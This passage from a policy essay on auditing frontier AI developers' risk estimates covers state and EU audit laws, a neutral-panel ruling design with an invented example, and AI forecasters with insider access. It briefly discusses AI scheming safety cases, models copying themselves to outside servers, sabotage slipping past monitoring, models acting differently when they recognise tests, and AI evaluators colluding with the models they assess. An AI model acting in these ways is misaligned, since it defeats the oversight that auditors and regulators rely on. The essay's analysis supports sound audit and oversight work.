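Comparisons between companies also give developers a reason to withhold information. Shlegeris points out that ratings which readers can easily compare put more pressure on developers to improve, but a developer that shares private information may then rank behind a rival that admitted nothing. He suggests that an assessor who mainly wants to inform people about the overall risk may therefore do better to avoid comparisons. He also says that his own organisation, Redwood Research, does not depend much on official relationships with developers. An assessor in that position is freer to give low ratings to developers that disclose nothing.

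### What American and European rules reward

Several new laws attach consequences to what developers tell auditors. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. From January 2028, frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the terms described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may insist that the auditor read it on site and take no notes. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee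 may not depend on the result.

Broad access makes a false statement riskier, because the auditor may find a document that contradicts it. The Act also protects employees who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to the public, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. These rules make it more likely that someone will expose Ben, but they have less effect on Ana because her colleagues may share her sincere view of the evidence.

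The Illinois auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which requires developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The Act does not require the auditor to estimate the risk separately. Cooley expects these audits to involve substantiating developers' judgments about catastrophic risk, so an auditor may still challenge a careless estimate. But a developer that follows its own procedures and estimates 22, when a neutral panel would have estimated 40, might well pass.

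In some ways, the Act discourages candour. The auditor must describe every material deviation from the rules and the reason for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send a copy to the state's attorney general, who alone can sue under the Act. Latham & Watkins describe the attorney general's copy as redacted, while Cooley says only that the developer provides the report. The difference matters because an employee will speak more freely to an auditor if the attorney general won't read the full answer. A developer is also more likely to deviate from a framework that makes precise and ambitious promises, so it has a reason to write a vague one.

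Incident-reporting rules create a similar problem. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so searching old transcripts can create a duty to report that the company might have avoided by not looking. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because its staff were assembling material for METR. Heavy penalties for such discoveries would discourage companies from searching.

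Illinois limits that danger by keeping the consequences modest. The Act creates no right for private citizens to sue, and it exempts specified information from public-records requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The attorney general can seek at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the audit rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Low fines make it cheap to hide a violation as well as to admit one. Other lawsuits could cost much more, and the audit findings might serve as evidence in them.

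California chose a voluntary approach in SB 813, which is now law and takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The legislature passed it on 30 August, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September along with a companion bill, AB 1405, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Weil wrote that the bill had failed in that year's session, but he did so on 29 July, before the legislature passed it.

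Under SB 813, California will approve "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls them "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system goes beyond the legal minimum. AB 1405 requires ordinary AI auditors to register with the state from 2029. A later order from the governor moved some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for its subject at the developer.

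Audits are voluntary under these laws, but commissioning one may reduce a developer's legal liability for harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This favors developers that expect a good result, because one that expects a bad result can decline the audit, and the public can't tell whether it is hiding a problem or saving money. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a court could still obtain a developer's admission long after the model is out of use.

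Weil objects to the full legal shield he understood SB 813 to offer. Without a shield, a developer has a reason to reduce risk in any way that costs less than the harm it prevents, but with one it has a reason to do only what earns the shield. It would also disclose little beyond what the standard required. A partial reduction in liability weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Connecticut has set up a pilot with a similar compromise, in which certification by one of up to five approved organisations helps a company in court without fully protecting it.

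Newsom's order of 18 September also raises the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. Verifiers on site could notice evidence that a developer would never think to send them, so the developer would have less control over what they see. They could also ask about a remark made in a meeting before anyone had carefully reworded it in writing. But staff might stop making such remarks if they thought any of them could end up in a report to the state.

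The federal FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verification organisations, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers. A developer that admitted a problem to its verifier would, in effect, be telling the government. Weil's objection to verifiers that developers choose and pay applies here too. Brundage has raised the possibility of a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select", which would stop developers from seeking out a verifier that asked fewer questions.

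The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models deals more directly with missing evidence. AVERI notes that companies that sign the code must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. If those companies withhold evidence that an evaluator needs, they may be breaking a commitment, so an auditor has better reason to treat it as a bad sign. How much a developer gains from candour depends on what "adequate" means in practice. If a week of access to a finished model satisfies the code, a developer can still withhold the most revealing evidence.

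## How could a neutral judge's ruling be built into an AI audit?

No AI developer appears to have published a trial of the neutral-judge method, so the design below is based on the experiments in earlier sections and a few related proposals. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

In *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems*, Gooen (2018) described the general idea, which is to have people predict what a careful evaluation would conclude, so that only a few of many questions need an expensive evaluation. He listed quantitative risk estimates among the possible uses. *Part 2 amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports a small trial of a version of this, using claims about history. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the reliability of books, picked ten claims from a book on the Industrial Revolution. Forecasters predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to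 be after about 45 minutes of research, without knowing which claims she would research. She then researched eight of the ten, drawn at random.

The main group, 19 people with an interest in forecasting, predicted the judge's conclusions well. Their combined score was roughly what someone would get for giving a 70% chance to an event that then happened. A later group of online workers scored much worse, about the same as giving that event a 5% chance, though they put in less effort and did not know who the judge was. The trial suggests that people can predict a careful judge's conclusions. It does not show that doing so removes a bias, because none of the forecasters had an obvious reason to want the claims to be true.

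Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory government insurance scheme whose fees depend on a survey of experts, including those who work for the developers. Under a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents estimate the risks, predict what others will say, and earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Because a developer would want a low fee, Trout suggests ignoring its own answers when calculating that fee. An auditor could take the same precaution. If a low estimate can't help a developer win approval for a release, the developer has much less reason to report a lower number than its staff believe.

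### From a risk report to a set of rulings

The auditor first splits the risk report into separate claims and attaches the same question to each, such as "What is the probability that this claim is false?" The claims have to be precise, or the developer and the panel may answer different questions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes this problem in a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose a threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" might extend to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Each claim should therefore specify the model, the tools it can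 use, where people will use it, and the date when the claim expires.

Next, the auditor assembles one evidence file and closes it on a fixed date. Everyone who makes a prediction or a ruling reads the same file. If the developer can't include some evidence, the file should at least contain a note that the evidence exists and an explanation of its role in the argument, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. The auditor keeps a dated copy so that nobody can later dispute what evidence the panel had.

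Two teams then work from the file. The developer's team defends the risk report, and a second team, the opponent that a developer usually lacks, argues that the risk is higher. Barrett and colleagues took on a similar role by setting out to show that Gemini was unsafe to deploy. They found two accidents that count against DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and neither required anyone to be good at hiding what they were doing. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a faulty software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

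The auditor should choose the second team by lot from qualified employees and outsiders, because volunteers would probably be people who already thought AI was dangerous. Members of both teams privately list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Each member then writes down an estimate and a predicted ruling for every claim, and the auditor seals these before either team sees the other's. The teams keep their lists so that nobody has to worry about a lawyer or a court reading them. The auditor rewards both teams only for accurate predictions, because a reward for finding danger would give the second team a reason to exaggerate.

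The auditor seals the predictions and only then draws some of the claims at random for a full ruling. An outside body also chooses the panel at random, much as the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors to factories. The panel reads the file and both teams' arguments but not their predictions. Van Nostrand judged under a similar restriction in the history trial. She could read the forecasters' sources, but the organisers had removed the forecasters' opinions and numbers. Each panel member should also write down a number before the group discusses the claim, which reduces the risk that everyone follows the first confident speaker. The ruling is the median of the final numbers.

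Finally, the auditor publishes both teams' signed errors and gives the teams the panel's reasons. Without those reasons, Ana would learn that her estimate was 12 points too low but not which transcripts she had misread.

### An invented example

Suppose Ana's team defends six claims about a new model. The claims and numbers in this table are invented. Each number is the probability, in percent, that the claim is false, so a negative signed error means that a team expected the panel to be less worried than it was.

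| Claim | Ana's team predicts | Opposing team predicts | Panel rules | Ana's team's signed error | Opposing team's signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't copy itself to an outside server | 10 | 30 | 22 | −12 | +8 |
| Monitoring would catch 90% of sabotage attempts | 25 | 60 | 45 | −20 | +15 |
| The model behaves the same when it recognises a test | 30 | 55 | Not drawn | | |
| The bioweapon filters were on for all outside users | 5 | 15 | 4 | +1 | +11 |
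| No employee can switch off monitoring alone | 10 | 20 | Not drawn | | |
| The model can't do an entry-level researcher's job | 20 | 50 | 33 | −13 | +17 |

Over the four rulings, the average signed error is −11 points for Ana's team and about +13 for the opposing team. Both teams therefore contribute nearly equally to the average gap of almost 24 points between their predictions.

Four rulings are too few to show that Ana's team is biased by 11 points. Even if the four errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −25 to +3, so the team may just have had bad luck with the claims that the auditor drew.

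The midpoint between the two predictions is close to the panel's ruling on most of the drawn claims. For the undrawn claim about recognising tests, the midpoint is 42.5, which the auditor could treat as a rough guess at the panel's ruling. This works only if the two teams err by similar amounts, as the buyers' and sellers' agents did in Moore and colleagues' experiments. Using the midpoint would also bring back an incentive to misreport, because either team could move it by exaggerating. The auditor can safely use it to decide where to look next, but not whether the company may release the model.

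### How many rulings would reveal a bias?

Suppose a developer's predictions are 8 points too low on average, and its individual errors have a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of n independent errors then has a standard error of 15/√n. To count as significant at the 5% level, the average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true bias were exactly that large, chance would push the average back under the line half the time. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the bias needs it to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total:

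8 = 2.8 × 15/√n

n = (2.8 × 15/8)² ≈ 27.6

The auditor therefore needs about 28 independent rulings, or a couple more if the auditor also has to estimate the spread from them. Detecting a smaller bias would take many more rulings, about 110 for a bias of 4 points.

A report with 28 claims would not be enough, because claims in one report share evidence. If Ana's colleagues trust a search of old transcripts and the panel doesn't, they will predict too low a number for every claim that depends on the search. The auditor would be counting one misjudgment many times. If the errors on any two claims in a report have a correlation of ρ, then m rulings are worth only

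m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten rulings and a correlation of 0.3, that is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. Ruling on hundreds of claims in the same report would never raise it above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

At 2.7 independent rulings per report, the auditor would need 11 reports to collect 28 rulings. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026. At that pace, 11 reports would take more than five years, and by then many of the staff would have left and the models would be very different. Five developers reporting at the same pace could supply 11 reports in little more than a year, but their combined average would show a bias across the industry, not which company was responsible.

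The auditor would learn about the prediction gap sooner, because both teams make predictions about every claim, whether or not the panel rules on it. But a steady gap could also reflect different background beliefs. To isolate the effect of taking a side, the auditor could recruit some outsiders and randomly assign them to the two teams.

### Where the design could fail

The panel can rule only on what is in the file, so a developer that leaves out a failed filter can still get a signed error near zero. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 show how much a developer can control the evidence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and discussions with engineers. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent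 at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from one of the four, Apollo Research, on grounds such as security or intellectual property, and will choose which employees Apollo can interview. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that it fell short of that promise, but called the assessors credible and was glad that the work was happening at all.

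The best answer is for the auditor to choose part of the file, by randomly sampling incident records and deciding whom to interview. The auditor should also reopen the file whenever important evidence emerges later. The panel would rule again, and the auditor would publish the change beside the original signed error. If the rulings on a developer kept getting worse after the auditor reopened its files, readers would learn of a problem that the original signed errors did not show. Reopening a file still depends on someone finding the missing evidence.

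A developer could also learn the panel's habits and predict its usual number without rereading anything. Drawing a new panel from a large pool after the predictions are sealed would make this harder. In *Why Normative Markets?*, Abramowicz (2008) makes a similar argument about markets that forecast the opinion of a randomly chosen decision maker, where one person's quirks matter less because traders don't know who will decide. But predictions may then be less accurate, as they were among the online workers who did not know about Van Nostrand. Publishing past rulings with their reasons would help honest teams, though it would also give everyone a number to copy. Some learning is welcome, and the method is working if Ana discovers that neutral readers give little weight to artificial tests and starts to wonder whether they are right.

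The panel may lack expertise or adequate methods for judging AI. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. The outside team that investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes the team's admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A panel with a long evidence file might also have to delegate analysis to AI agents.

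Panels could include engineers from other safety-critical industries as well as AI specialists. The six-person team that reviewed DeepMind's argument had this mix, and some members had never worked on a safety case before. To check a panel's reliability, the auditor could have a second panel rule on some of the same claims without seeing the first panel's answers. Van Nostrand checked herself by researching two of her eight claims for three more hours each and returning to her notes on the others a week later, and her judgments were highly consistent. But a judge can be consistently wrong, so the auditor should also include a few claims whose answers are already known, such as the result of a finished test that is not in the file. If the panel does badly on those, readers should give its other rulings less weight. This design would not expose an error that the panel, the developer and the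 auditor all share.

Secrecy is easier to handle, because a signed error reveals little about the evidence behind it. The auditor could publish "claim 7, cybersecurity, −12" and keep the claim's wording confidential. It could also let the developer approve which confidential facts appear in the panel's reasons, as METR did in its joint assessment of four companies, as long as the developer couldn't veto the numbers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists ways to protect the file itself, such as tiered access, in which fewer people see the most sensitive material, and clean rooms, where reviewers work with material under tight security. The public still couldn't see the evidence, so people would have to trust the panel's reading of it.

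Cost and delay may be the most practical obstacles. The DeepMind review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. It covered a single published argument, with little help from the company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a review of that length would take up most of the time between releases. In the history trial, getting predictions from the 19 forecasters cost about 20% more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, although the organisers had not tried to keep costs down.

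Drawing fewer claims from each report would greatly reduce the panel's work, though the auditor would wait longer for an answer because it would need more reports. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each ruling takes five panel members two days each, or ten working days in total. Ten rulings on each of 11 reports would take 1,100 working days. With the same correlation of 0.3, three rulings per report provide as much information as about 1.9 independent ones, so the auditor would need 15 reports but only 45 rulings, which would take 450 working days.

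If the auditor only wants to measure bias, the panel can finish after the release. But a ruling that monitoring is probably inadequate is much less useful once millions of people are using the model. For the few claims on which a release depends, the auditor could require a ruling beforehand. The auditor should report these rulings separately from those on randomly drawn claims, because a team that knows the panel will examine a claim may prepare its prediction more carefully.

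### AI forecasters with inside access

Another approach is to replace the developer's estimate with forecasts from outside the company. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or its contractor run several AI models as "evaluators", with read-only access to every frontier developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would independently forecast the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months under the developer's current plans. A high enough probability would trigger regulatory action, most naturally a pause in development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

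Abaluck's example of a forecast shows how precise the questions would have to be. It is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident will kill at least a million people by 1 June 2029 if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 to the public before June 2028 without enhanced safeguards. Access to the model must also have been a substantial cause of the incident. He leaves the choice of threshold for separate analysis, though he considers a 10% chance of human extinction within a year clearly too high.

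Employees could also forecast the risk in a staff prediction market, where they buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If the contract trades at 8 cents, the traders together put the chance at about 8%. Abaluck suggests that developers could run such markets alongside the evaluators and give employees starting money that they must use to trade, because prices are unreliable when few people take part. He offers no results from such a market at an AI developer.

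| Possible failure | AI forecasters with inside access | Staff prediction market |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld evidence | They read internal records directly, but people or models could hide some | Employees can trade on facts that never reached an auditor |
| Learning the judge's habits | Developers don't know which models will assess them, but could rehearse on public ones | No judge to learn about, unless contracts pay according to a panel's rulings |
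| Lack of expertise, or error | Individual models still trail the best human forecasters | Traders know the systems well but share the company's interests |
| Secrecy | Sealed computers release only probabilities and a confidential record for regulators | Prices reveal little, but the wording of a contract may reveal a problem |
| Cost and delay | Frequent updates once someone has built and tested the system | Fast and probably cheap, but a small staff may trade too little |

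Abaluck's evaluators would have a clear advantage over a panel that reads a fixed file, because they could notice evidence that the developer didn't think to include. However, a company has a strong reason to conceal information if a forecast can halt its main business. Abaluck would respond with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models, and criminal liability for wilful concealment, all of which are aimed at Ben. The evaluators would also read Ana's research notes, and might adopt her reassuring interpretation along with her data.

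The models' forecasting ability is a more immediate problem. Abaluck compared results on ForecastBench, a test that scores forecasts of real events, and found that the best language models had improved since 2024. They now seemed about as accurate as the median public participant, but still less accurate than superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that professional forecasters still lead individual AI systems on one leaderboard. It argues against trusting papers that claim parity based on questions with known answers, because information about the answers can leak into the test.

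Inside information might make up for some of this weakness. Abaluck would require the evaluators to match or beat human forecasters on more frequent events before anyone relied on them, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. But, as in the persuasion tournament, accuracy on such short-run questions may not show whose estimates of catastrophe to trust.

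AI evaluators could also collude with the models they assess. Abaluck suggests using models from different sources, hiding their identities from developers, and setting off an alert if they communicate. A human panel avoids this danger as long as it doesn't hand its reading to AI agents.

A staff market has the opposite strengths. An employee who knows that a filter has failed could buy a contract on a future incident without telling an auditor anything, though she would need anonymity from her managers. She may still have a financial reason not to trade. Suppose she owns $1 million of company shares, and a high contract price would delay a release and cut the shares' value by 1%. She would lose $10,000, perhaps to win $50 on the contract. A single trade would rarely move the price that far, but managers with much larger holdings could afford to trade enough to set the price they wanted.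 And if most employees sincerely share Ana's bias, the market will combine their views into an estimate that looks reliable but is too low.

Nobody could collect on a contract that pays out after human extinction. A market would therefore have to use events that people will live to see, or contracts that pay according to a panel's ruling, such as one cent per point. The second option would again require a neutral panel.

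An auditor could test both alternatives, the AI forecasters and the staff market, within the neutral-judge design. Each would submit a sealed prediction for every claim, and the auditor would score these against the same rulings as the two teams' predictions. If the AI forecasters predicted the panel's rulings accurately and without consistent bias, the auditor could use them to choose which of the claims that weren't drawn to examine more closely. The developer's team would still have to make its own predictions, because scoring a machine's forecast can't show whether Ana's judgment is biased.
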